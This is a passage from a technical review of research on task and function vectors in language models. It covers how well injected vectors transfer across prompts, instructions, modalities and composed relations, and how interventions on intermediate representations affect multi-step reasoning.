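The problem is clearer with capitals, where Llama's accuracy is only 8% even though it has learned the answer and a template such as "The capital of France is" leaves no doubt about the relation. This is probably because a base model continues the text instead of answering it, perhaps with "a city on the Seine". Nadaf counts an answer as correct only if it appears within the first five tokens. Worked examples lead the model to name the city immediately, and the vector may do the same. In that case, the vector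 that transfers so well between templates mostly carries an instruction to give a short answer.

The way he builds the vectors makes this more plausible. The word "capital" appears in the prompts both with and without examples, so the subtraction largely removes its contribution and leaves what the examples add, including the form of the answer.

One could test this by injecting the vector for a different relation. If the vector for plurals also raises accuracy on "The capital of France is", much of the benefit is unrelated to capitals. If only the vector for capitals helps, it must carry the relation, even though the prompt already names it.

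Comparing accuracies also understates the loss. For English to Spanish, the vector raises accuracy by about 27 points on its own template but only about 10 on the others, a loss of nearly two thirds of the benefit. Nadaf attributes the drop to a few source templates that produce weak vectors. A vector's accuracy on its own template strongly predicts its accuracy on others. For antonyms, accuracy on the vector's own template ranges from 10% for "{X} has the opposite meaning of" to 92% for "Given the word {X}, the antonym is". An operator would therefore have to check each vector before using it, even if the choice of target template hardly matters.

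The results are also best cases, because Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and strength. The paper is a single-author preprint, so an independent replication would be useful.

The two sets of results hardly conflict. Opiełka and colleagues find large differences when the prompt changes to multiple choice or another language, whereas Nadaf's templates are all in English and none is multiple-choice. His vectors are also of a different type, since they include the whole hidden state and not just the outputs of selected heads. A low similarity between two vectors also doesn't prove that their effects differ, because in Nadaf's data similarity barely predicts whether a vector will transfer. Together, the studies suggest that vectors tolerate rewording well if the prompt still asks an open-ended English question and names the relation, but are much less dependable when the type of question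 changes.

### Instructions and examples

People usually prompt a model with instructions rather than ten example word pairs. If the model formed the same internal representation of the task from both kinds of prompt, a vector from examples should match one from instructions. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 50 simple tasks, mainly in Llama models with three and eight billion parameters.

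They asked a much larger model to write instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", and used the five that worked best for each task. To measure a head's indirect effect, they also needed uninformative prompts for comparison. Instead of the scrambled examples used before, they chose meaningless sequences of tokens, passages of ordinary text, and instructions for other tasks, all about as probable to the model as the real instruction. They then followed the same steps as Todd and colleagues, with the top 20 heads.

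In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. But instructions and examples mostly select different heads, sharing seven of their top 20 in the 3B models and only four in the 8B models. Two random sets of 20 heads in the 8B models would share 0.4 on average, so the overlap is small but above chance. The heads chosen with instructions also have lower indirect effects, which suggests that the model spreads its processing of instructions over more components.

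Injecting both vectors together usually gave higher accuracy than injecting either alone, and Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors contain different information. However, adding two vectors also makes the injection stronger. When they added the same vector twice as a control, some models did about as well as with the two different vectors, so the benefit in those cases may come from strength alone.

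Davidson and colleagues made a second comparison that is harder to explain this way. They chose heads using one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, and recorded the heads' outputs on the other. All these mixed vectors did worse than vectors made with a single kind of prompt. They generally still worked fairly well when the heads were chosen with instructions and the outputs recorded on examples, but did worse the other way round. So the heads that matter for instructions seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads that matter for examples seem to play less of a part in following instructions.

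Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method misses. A concept vector might be such a representation, since the heads that represent a relation consistently are mostly not the ones selected by indirect effect. Nobody has yet extracted concept vectors from instructions and examples together, a natural next test. Until someone does, it would be unwise to assume that a vector extracted from examples represents the same task when a user asks for it in a sentence. Davidson and colleagues point out that having different representations of the same task also makes it harder to monitor which task a model is performing.

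### From numbers to letters

The concept vectors found so far are for relations between words. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues found no comparable vector for "next" and "previous". They compared familiar sequences, such as weekdays, with prompts in which the model had to pick the item before or after a marker. No attention head scored above 0.16 for representing the relation the same way across these prompts, while the best head for verbal relations scored 0.75. Yet the 70B model correctly answered 98% of the questions about familiar sequences and 62% of those with a marker, so it must have solved them in other ways.

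Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, asked a narrower question about the same relations, namely whether a vector that represents the change from "next" to "previous" among numbers causes the same change among letters. She tested the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on the integers from 0 to 15, the letters from a to p, and the sixteen four-digit binary strings.

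For the number 3, Shan subtracts the hidden state for "what comes after 3" from the hidden state for "what comes before 3". She then adds the difference to the state for "what comes after i". If the change from "after" to "before" carries over to letters, the model's answer should shift away from "j" and towards "h". The letter i is six places further along in the alphabet than 3 is in the numbers, so the vector can't succeed by copying the answer's position from the numbers.

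To measure the effect, let *M* be the log-probability of the right answer for "previous" minus that of the right answer for "next". The recovery is

*R* = (*M* with injection − *M* when asked for "next") / (*M* when asked for "previous" − *M* when asked for "next")

A recovery of 1 means that the injection moves the model as far as asking it for the previous letter would. For this case, Shan found an average recovery of 0.55 over both directions, numbers to letters and letters to numbers.

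Random vectors of the same length gave a recovery of about 0.03, so the direction of the vector matters. But a vector for the wrong change of operation still gave 0.29, so about half of the effect is not specific to changing "next" into "previous". Some of it could come from making "j" less likely, which raises *M* even if "h" becomes no more likely.

This was the only one of 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations that passed on two separate sets of prompts. That count may make transfer look rarer than it is, because most combinations failed before any injection. Shan required the model to answer at least 14 of 16 questions correctly for each operation and type of symbol, and only 12 combinations qualified on the first set and six on the second. Three of those six passed. Wording still mattered, because the same change between numbers and letters passed only on the second set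 when the prompt described the task differently.

Shan claims only a single case in one model. Her method uses a different vector for each number, so even if it succeeded completely, it wouldn't give an operator one vector for "previous" that works everywhere.

### From text to pictures

In 2025, another group of researchers went further by taking vectors from text and using them on pictures. Many models that accept images start from a model trained only on text, so the two may still represent words and ideas in much the same way. The researchers collected sentences about spatial relationships, counting and other visual topics, and ran them through the text-only model. For each topic, they subtracted the average hidden state of ordinary words from that of words related to the topic. They then added the result to the image model's hidden states while it processed a picture.

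In one model, this raised accuracy on a counting test from 59.8% to 94.0%. The largest gain on a test of spatial relations was 15.8 points. Averaged over several datasets, the simplest vectors gained 7.6 points, while prompting the model to pay attention to positions or numbers gained only 1.0. The researchers tuned the layer and strength on one benchmark and kept them for the others, so the gains don't depend on retuning these settings for each test. However, they did use 25 or 50 examples from each new dataset to decide whether to steer the image tokens, the text tokens or both.

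The vectors clearly contain something useful for both text and images, but one vector stands for "spatial relationships" in general, and it is the same whether the right answer is "above" or "below". It probably makes the model attend more to positions, and the question and picture then determine the answer. Showing that a relation itself carries over would require a vector for "above", taken from text, that makes the model name the object above the cup when the prompt doesn't say which object to name.

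## Can one vector hold any relation, and can vectors be added together?

An injected vector is the same for every query, so whatever distinguishes "Paris" from "Rome" must come from the rest of the model. Dong, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that many relations are too complicated for one vector to specify. Their linear combination conjecture is that an injected task vector acts as a single worked example, which the model forms as a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt.

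### A vector as a single example

The argument starts from a simplified transformer that has only attention layers and is trained on a purely numerical task. Each prompt contains pairs of vectors (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) with *y*ᵢ = *Wx*ᵢ for some matrix *W* that the model doesn't see, and the model must predict the output for a new *x*. Earlier work had shown that the best single attention layer in effect estimates *W*, up to a constant factor, as

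*W*′ = Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ

and answers *W*′*x*. Each term *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ is a matrix that turns any input into a multiple of *y*ᵢ, and the multiple is larger the more the input resembles *x*ᵢ.

Now suppose the model merges the examples into one, with weights βᵢ. The merged input is *x̄* = Σ βᵢ*x*ᵢ, the merged output is *ȳ* = Σ βᵢ*y*ᵢ, and the estimate becomes

*W*′ = *ȳx̄*ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so its output for any query is a multiple of *ȳ*. Dong and colleagues therefore predict that a task vector will fail on mappings that need a matrix of higher rank.

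The simplest such mapping swaps two items. Let *e*₁ = (1, 0) and *e*₂ = (0, 1), and let the examples be *e*₁ → *e*₂ and *e*₂ → *e*₁. If the model keeps the examples separate, *W*′ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and both queries get the correct answer. If the model merges them with equal weights, they become the single example (1, 1) → (1, 1). Then every entry of *W*′ is 1, and both queries get the incorrect answer (1, 1).

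This example fits the paper's setting, but the result depends on the weights. With weights of 2 and 1, the merged example is (2, 1) → (1, 2). The model scores *e*₂ higher for both queries, so it is right half the time. With weights of 1 and −1, the merged example is (1, −1) → (−1, 1). The query *e*₁ gives (−1, 1) and the query *e*₂ gives (1, −1), so the right item scores higher both times, even though the matrix still has rank one. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can send *x* to exactly *y* and *y* to exactly *x* only if *y* equals *x* or −*x*, but a language model only has to score the right answer above the others. Attention weights in ordinary transformers are never negative, so the equal-weights case is more realistic than the case with weights of 1 and −1. However, the matrix that a head applies could still reverse a sign.

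To test the prediction on a real model, Dong and colleagues combined ordinary tasks with their inverses. A prompt for the combined case task might contain "a → A", "B → b" and "c → C", and then end with "D →". They compared ten worked examples with an injected vector in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Ten examples, both directions | Vector, both directions |
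|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Present to past tense | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Antonym | – | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |

The case task is the clearest failure. The vector still leads the model to the right letter, but the choice between upper and lower case is close to chance. The results for French and the past tense are weaker evidence, because ten examples didn't work well on those tasks either.

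Dong and colleagues say that the two exceptions also fit their theory, since copying is the case *y* = *x* and antonyms are the case *y* = −*x*. The claim about antonyms is hard to accept, because multiplying a hidden state by −1 would reverse everything about the word. The hidden states of "hot" and "cold" should have a lot in common, since both words are common adjectives for temperature.

The rank limit also predicts too many failures. Merging "France → Paris" with "Italy → Rome" would give both countries the same mixture of Paris and Rome, so a vector that could only produce a rank-one map should fail on capitals and on one-way translation. Yet the English-to-French vector scored 84%. Todd and colleagues also extracted a "next item" vector that made GPT-J continue "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a", where it had previously repeated the query. Moving every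 day of the week forward by one takes a matrix of rank two or more, even if the model arranges the days in a circle. The trained weights must therefore compute much of the mapping, so we can't use the rank of the merged example to predict which relations will fail.

A simpler explanation is that the model has one operation for "make upper case" and another for "make lower case", but none for "switch the case". A vector averaged over mixed examples would then contain half of each operation. On this account, antonyms work because the single idea of an opposite covers both directions. A relation such as "spouse of" could distinguish the two explanations, because it also swaps two items but has a single name. A vector for it should fail if the rank limit is the cause and work if the simpler explanation is right.

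The other half of the conjecture, that the model forms the vector by mixing the examples, has better evidence. In LLaMA, the final arrow draws information from all the example outputs at layer 12, just before the layer where injection works best. In the simplified transformers, an injected vector does about as well as one worked example. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, it often does much better than one example (85% against 56% on grammatical tasks, and 74% against 58% on translation), so if the vector acts as one example, that example must be unusually clear.

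Dong and colleagues also tried to fix this by injecting a different vector at every arrow, rather than one at the last arrow, in a prompt that also contained worked examples. If one vector is too limited for two-way tasks, several should help a lot, but accuracy on those tasks rose by only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points over a single vector, which is about the size of the variation between trials.

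### Relations with several right answers

Most of the tests so far accept only one right answer for each query, but many relations allow several. "Less than" links 3 to every larger number, and a word can have several synonyms.

Having several right answers is not in itself a problem for a vector, because the model can spread its probability over all of them. But if "3 → 4" and "7 → 8" are merged, with each number given its own direction, every query gets 4 and 8 in equal measure. For the relation "less than", both answers are right for 3, but 4 is wrong for 7. The model therefore has to use the query to choose, as it does with ordinary functions.

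Accuracy is harder to interpret when a query has several right answers. If there are four equally good ones and the test accepts only one, a perfect model scores 25%. This may partly explain why synonym vectors do so much worse than antonym vectors. An operator faces a related problem, because a vector for "a number larger than" doesn't determine which larger number the model will name.

Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025), in *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, tested how well models learn such relations from examples. They used two partial orders, "less than" and "divides". In a partial order, if *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*, and two different items can't each come before the other. Some pairs may have no order. For example, neither 4 nor 6 divides the other.

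Their prompts gave the rules of the relation and then only its immediate links, such as 1 < 2 and 2 < 3, up to some number *k*. The model had to judge whether each of 50 new pairs (30 for "divides") was true or false, and each pair had at least one number between *k* + 1 and *k* + *c*. To answer correctly, it had to chain links and extend the order beyond the numbers in the prompt. They varied *k* and *c* from 1 to 150 for five open models, and from 1 to 75 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini.

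More examples often didn't help. On "less than", average accuracy levelled off for Llama 3 and Mathstral and fell slightly for Gemma 2 and Qwen2-Math as examples were added. Most models did much worse when the same numbers were written in binary, so they had not learned a general rule for comparing strings of digits. On "divides", examples helped several models up to a point. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved sharply until about 40 examples and then stopped improving. GPT-4o-mini got worse at "divides" as the new numbers went further beyond those in the examples.

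If the examples in a prompt don't convey a relation, a vector extracted from them probably won't either, so these results suggest a limit on what extraction can capture. However, the experiments measured answers to prompts and did not inject any vectors. The true-or-false questions also tested whether a model can recognise a relation, not whether it can produce one of the relation's many answers. All the examples were true pairs, and the model had to answer dozens of questions in one reply. Either could have lowered accuracy for reasons unrelated to partial orders. These models are also several generations old.

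### Adding and subtracting tasks

If one vector can't specify a complicated task, perhaps a sum of several can. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for three tasks, which were to copy the first item (Italy), copy the last item (France) and name the capital of the first item (Rome). From these they built a vector for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last item (Paris):

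*v*(last, capital) = *v*(last, copy) + *v*(first, capital) − *v*(first, copy)

The formula works if each vector is the sum of one part for the position and another for what to do with the item. "First" and "copy" are then each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave "last" and "capital".

They did the same for seven other operations and compared the sum with a vector extracted directly from examples of the fourth task. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models.

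| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: ten examples | Extracted vector | Sum | Llama 2 70B: ten examples | Extracted vector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| Capitalised first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% | 67% | 60% | 68% |
| Company that makes a product | 35% | 30% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 34% |
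| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% | 98% | 69% | 69% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In Llama 2 70B, the sum does at least as well as the extracted vector on every task. In GPT-J, it does so on every task except French, and for capitals it is nearly twice as accurate as prompting with ten worked examples. Perhaps the combined task is hard for GPT-J to infer from lists, but the model can perform it once the vector specifies it.

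The low scores have more than one cause. In Llama 2 70B, the summed vector fails to translate the last item into French, but so does the extracted vector, so addition isn't the cause. The pattern is similar for past tenses in GPT-J, where ten examples give 89% but neither vector exceeds 29%. Addition itself fails in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the extracted vector scores 73% on capitals and the sum only 37%, although the same sum works well in both the smaller and the larger model. An operator could not have predicted this failure from the formula.

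Todd and colleagues suggest that the sums work because choosing a word from a list and transforming it are different parts of the task, possibly handled by different mechanisms. All eight tasks combine a choice of position with one transformation, so none of them tests adding two transformations, such as "antonym" and "English to French".

### Mixing relations to match an example

Todd et al. chose by hand which vectors to add, whereas Fu et al. and Kang et al. used an example to determine which ones to add. They call the result a composite function vector, and Fu et al. use it for diagonal directions such as "above right", for which they had no vector.

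They start from four vectors, for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of". The source example is a picture with a marked pair of objects, *x*₁ and *y*₁, say a cup with a lamp above it and to the right. They give the model the picture and the word "cup", inject each vector *v*(*t*) in turn, and record the probability of "lamp". Each vector's weight is its share of the total:

*w*(*t*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*₁, *v*(*t*)) / Σ P(*y*₁ | *x*₁, *v*(*t*′)), summing over all four relations *t*′

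*v*(composite) = Σ *w*(*t*) *v*(*t*)

If the four probabilities are 0.30 for "above", 0.02 for "below", 0.01 for "left of" and 0.27 for "right of" (invented numbers), the weights are 0.50, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.45. The researchers then inject the composite vector while the model processes a new picture with a new query object and no examples.

On 1,000 such problems, Qwen3-VL scored 45.1% with the composite, compared with 28.7% with four worked examples. OpenFlamingo scored 16.8%, compared with 8.1%.

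The improvement in OpenFlamingo probably has little to do with spatial direction. Its four base vectors are almost parallel, so every mixture of them is nearly the same vector. Assuming the vectors have equal length, the similarities that Fu and colleagues report imply that an even mix of "above" and "right of" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with an even mix of "below" and "left of", the opposite diagonal. If these scenes, like the others, have five objects besides the query, the model's 16.8% accuracy is also below the 20% it would get by naming one of them at random.

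Qwen3-VL's vectors differ much more, with similarities between −0.02 and 0.56, and the same calculation gives 0.27 for the opposite diagonals. Its score of 45.1% is far above chance but doesn't show that the model combined two directions. Suppose the "above" vector alone made it name one of the two upper objects at random. It would be right about half the time when the answer was above left or above right, so a method that only picked the better of "above" and "below" could score about 50%. Fu and colleagues compare the composite with worked examples but not with the best single vector, so we can't tell whether the second direction added anything.

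### Analogies between distant subjects

Kang and colleagues use composites for word analogies such as "blindness : sight :: poverty : ?", where the expected answer is "money". They have 118 trained vectors, and the first pair again sets the weights. They inject each vector, record the probability that "blindness" leads to "sight", and pass the 118 probabilities through a softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. A trained affine map then adjusts the weights:

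*w* = *A* · softmax(*P*) + *b*

The map is needed partly because the 118 relations overlap. For example, "opposite" appears in three of the source datasets. *A* and *b* were trained on 2,430 analogies built from the same word pairs as the vectors.

They tested the composites on 40 near analogies (the answer to "blindness : sight" is about deafness), 40 far ones that link different subjects, and 374 questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. An answer counted as correct if the expected word was among the top five.

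| Model | Near: no injection | Near: composite | Far: no injection | Far: composite | SAT: no injection | SAT: composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50.0% | 58.5% | 22.5% | 44.5% | 19.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-J | 75.0% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 61.0% | 33.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 77.5% | 74.5% | 60.0% | 74.5% | 51.9% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 87.5% | 85.0% | 57.5% | 74.0% | 52.7% | 58.8% |

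Accuracy on far analogies rises in every model, by 14.5 to 22 points, but there are only 40 problems, so each counts for 2.5 points. The SAT gains in the two Llama models are smaller than the variation between runs, about 9 points. The Llama models get slightly worse at near analogies. Accuracy also falls on most relations in a separate set of 2,000 mostly easy analogies. On word formation (such as "able : unable"), Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 87.0%. Kang and colleagues suggest that the models solve easy analogies by simple word association, and that the injection makes them rely on it less. If so, an operator would have to know how hard an analogy is before deciding whether to use the injection.

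The quality of the base vectors matters a great deal. Composites made from extracted vectors instead of trained ones, without the affine map, lowered SAT accuracy from 51.9% to 46.9% in one Llama model and from 52.7% to 48.9% in the other.

The formula for the weights also makes it unclear what the composites contain. A softmax applied to probabilities gives them similar weights, because they all lie between 0 and 1. Even if one vector made "sight" certain and the other 117 made it impossible, the first would get a weight of 2.3% and each of the others 0.8%. If the formula is taken literally, the composite before the affine map is close to a plain average of all 118 vectors and almost the same for every analogy. Yet on far analogies in the Llama models, it did about as well without the map (75.0% and 72.0%) as with it. The gain there might therefore come from something that all the vectors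 share, such as an instruction to answer with a related word. Injecting the plain average would test this. If Kang and colleagues in fact applied the softmax to log-probabilities, the weights would be much more selective and this objection would not apply.

### Which relations should add?

"Above" and "right of" are good candidates for addition because they are independent conditions on the same answer. An object above the cup may or may not also be to its right. If the "above" vector raises the scores of all the higher objects, and the "right of" vector raises the scores of all the objects further right, only an object at the upper right has its score raised by both.

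However, the weights in a composite add up to one, so each direction acts at about half strength. Suppose each vector at full strength adds 2 to the scores of the objects that fit it, and the four diagonal objects start with equal scores. At half strength, the upper-right object, which is the correct answer, gains 2, two others gain 1 each and the last gains nothing, so the correct answer has a probability of 53%. At full strength, its probability would be 78%. Fu and colleagues mention fixed half-and-half mixtures as a possible improvement, but a plain sum might work better if it doesn't push the hidden state too far.

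If Todd and colleagues are right, position and transformation vectors can be added for a different reason. "Last" determines which word the model takes from the list and "capital" determines what it does with that word, so the two instructions don't conflict.

Most pairs of relations have neither property. "Capital of" and "currency of" both specify what the model should do with "France", and no word is both a capital and a currency, so their sum could at best produce one answer or the other. "Next" and "previous" are opposites, so their sum might not specify a clear task. A condition such as "above but not to the right" would require subtracting a vector, which Fu and colleagues' weights can't do because they are never negative.

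Addition also ignores order. The mother of someone's father is a different person from the father of their mother, but *v*(mother) + *v*(father) is the same vector in either order. The sum therefore can't specify which grandparent to name, even if each vector works well alone. To apply one relation to the result of another, the model needs some other way to distinguish the first step from the second.

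## Does control of one relation extend to reasoning in several steps?

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to apply two relations in order, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers call Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, the bridge entity. A sum of two vectors can't specify which relation to apply first, but a model's layers run in a fixed order. Earlier layers could find the state and write it to the residual stream, where later layers could read it and find its capital.

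If the parts for the two relations are modular, the part for "capital of" should work on whatever state it receives. Replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, without changing the question, should then change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the model has only memorised that the answer for Dallas is Austin, the replacement should make no difference.

### Replacing Texas with California

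In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using 30 million "features", units that are active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. They then traced how these features influence one another on a given prompt. On the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin".

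Lindsey and colleagues checked this in the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected a group that promotes the names of capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened that group but hardly affected the "Texas" features. Some of this pattern follows from the procedure, which holds the earlier layers at fixed values, so they give most weight to the model's actual answers. Those also changed sensibly, since the model named other state capitals when "Dallas" was suppressed.

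The researchers took the "California" features from the same question asked about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements worked too, but places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger injection. An operator therefore couldn't assume that the strength that works for California will work for every replacement.

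Lindsey and colleagues report individual swaps and no success rate, so we don't know how often the answer changes to match the swap. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present selected successes to show that a mechanism exists, not that it is common. They also found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas. A shortcut would still push the answer towards Austin whatever state we insert. In a joint replication by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found both routes in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model.

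Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons. For the Dallas question, an automatic search found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups and multiplied each group's activity by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. Scaling five of the six groups could change the top answer, but scaling the group for the word "state", which helps to specify the first relation, could not.

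They then tested a single neuron from layer 23 on 50 questions about state capitals. By changing its activity, they could make the model name the state instead of the capital in most cases, answering "Texas" where it had answered "Austin". This gives some control over whether the model applies "capital of", but doesn't make it apply another relation, such as "largest city of". The California swap doesn't do that either, because it changes the item and leaves both relations unchanged.

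Researchers at Anthropic described a more general way to swap concepts in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every token in the vocabulary, they compute a direction in the hidden state that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Let *u* be the direction for "Texas" and *w* the one for "California". The hidden state is then

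*h* = *au* + *bw* + *r*

where *r* is at right angles to both directions. The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else unchanged:

*h*′ = *bu* + *aw* + *r*

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.5, the new state contains 3 of "California" and 0.5 of "Texas". The swap reuses the existing amounts, so the operator doesn't have to choose a strength.

Anthropic's researchers report that these directions carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. They also report that the intermediate steps of a multi-step maths problem appear along these directions in the right order. When the researchers suppress the directions, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers call it an imperfect tool.

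A swap can also fail completely. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tested a model that handles both images and text on problems with an intermediate value. In one example, the intermediate value was 2 and the next step was to add 3. The researchers replaced one token's hidden state with its counterpart from a problem whose intermediate value was 12, which should have changed the answer from 5 to 15. In 384 trials, the model never gave the predicted answer and changed its answer in only 13. The model may keep the intermediate value in several tokens or layers, so replacing one token's state would not be enough. Still, an operator who had found the value in that token could not have controlled the next step by replacing the token's state.

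### How often do models take both steps?

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both steps in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To detect the first step, they converted the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" into probabilities for the next token and compared the probability of "Stevie" with its probability when the song was "Thriller". If the model identifies the singer, "Stevie" should be more likely with "Superstition". The bridge entity's name was more likely with the original wording on about 70% of prompts.

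The test for the second step changed the hidden state to strengthen the recall of "Stevie", then checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer to the direct prompt, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened about 60% of the time. Both tests succeeded on about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

Each test would succeed 50% of the time by chance, because a change in either direction is equally likely if the model does nothing relevant. If the two tests were independent, both would succeed 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). On average, then, the second step seems no more likely to work when the first has worked. But results varied widely between kinds of question. For up to 23% of the 52 combinations of relations, both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

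Models can use shortcuts to answer questions about real people and places. Questions about links stated only in the prompt can avoid this problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a model the birth years of three people, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. The model only has to follow one link and look up one year. Most models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, stayed close to the 33.3% they would get by guessing. Other wordings and answer formats did not change this. The largest transformers showed a first sign of the ability, but no model answered reliably.

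These models were small and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so the result doesn't show what the largest current models can do. But it suggests that state capitals are an unusually favourable case. If a model answers the Dallas question partly from a memorised association, its success is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning in general. Such associations would also make an edit to the model's weights less effective, since changing the underlying fact would leave the memorised answer in place.

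### When the first step finishes late

A model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that models often retrieve the bridge entity correctly but their higher layers then don't use it. One explanation is that a token passes through each layer only once, and not every layer can look up every fact. Suppose a 32-layer model can look up capitals only in layers 8 to 20. If "Texas" reaches the last token at layer 14, layers 15 to 20 can still find "Austin", but if it arrives at layer 22, those layers have already run.

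Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this explanation with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which leads through John Lennon to Yoko Ono. To reduce shortcuts, they removed prompts that the model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". For each model, they kept one group of prompts that it answered correctly and another where it answered the two separate questions correctly but failed on the combined one.

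They then looked for the layer at which "John Lennon" first becomes readable. They copied the hidden state of "Imagine" into a new prompt that leads the model to describe whatever item it is given, and checked whether the model named Lennon. This method recovered the intermediate answer for 41% to 78% of questions, mostly with states from early layers. The final answer, "Yoko Ono", became readable at the last token of the prompt, usually in later layers.

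To give the model more time, they took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position and ran the model again. They call this back-patching. The table shows the results of back-patching at the last token, along with the average layer at which the bridge entity first became readable.

| Model | Layers | Bridge readable, right answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching could correct |
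|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

Back-patching supports the timing explanation because it corrects many answers without adding knowledge. However, Biran and colleagues counted a success if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations. Some successes could therefore be luck, and applying the same number of random changes to the hidden state would show how many. The researchers acknowledge that the method isn't practical yet, since an operator wouldn't know which combination to choose.

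The layer averages support the explanation less clearly. The bridge entity appeared noticeably later for wrong answers in Llama 3 8B, but the difference was tiny in Llama 2 7B, and in two models the entity appeared earlier for wrong answers. Its late appearance probably causes some of the failures, but not all.

Timing also creates a problem for injection. Extracted function vectors have to be injected early, usually about a third of the way through the model, or around layer 11 in Llama 3 8B. But when the model answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at the last token at layer 14 on average. A vector for "capital of" injected at the usual layer might therefore be too early for Texas, and the model could apply the relation to Dallas. Or the vector might stay in the residual stream and take effect once Texas appears. Experiments on one-step questions can't distinguish these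 possibilities, because the prompt already contains the item the relation applies to.

### Does writing out the steps help?

If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before naming the capital, "Texas" becomes part of the input and the next step can use all the layers again. Biran and colleagues expect written-out reasoning to improve answers far more than back-patching would. Written-out reasoning also lets an operator see each intermediate result and intervene between steps.

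This helps with control only if the model uses what it has written. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests this with chains of facts about made-up entities, all listed in the prompt. The model writes each intermediate entity on its own line, followed by the answer. The researchers replace the internal representation of one written entity with that of another and check whether the final answer changes to the one implied by the new entity. For comparison, they make replacements at random positions, after the model has answered, and with entities that aren't in the list.

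Replacements no longer affected the answer when they were made in layers after the model had used the written step. An operator therefore still has to intervene at the right layer, even though the model starts a new pass through its layers for each token.

Errors can also add up over several steps. The best trained vectors work 90% of the time on simple relations. At that rate, if each step in a five-step chain needed its own injection and the errors were independent, all five steps would succeed only 59% of the time.

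### Steering a habit

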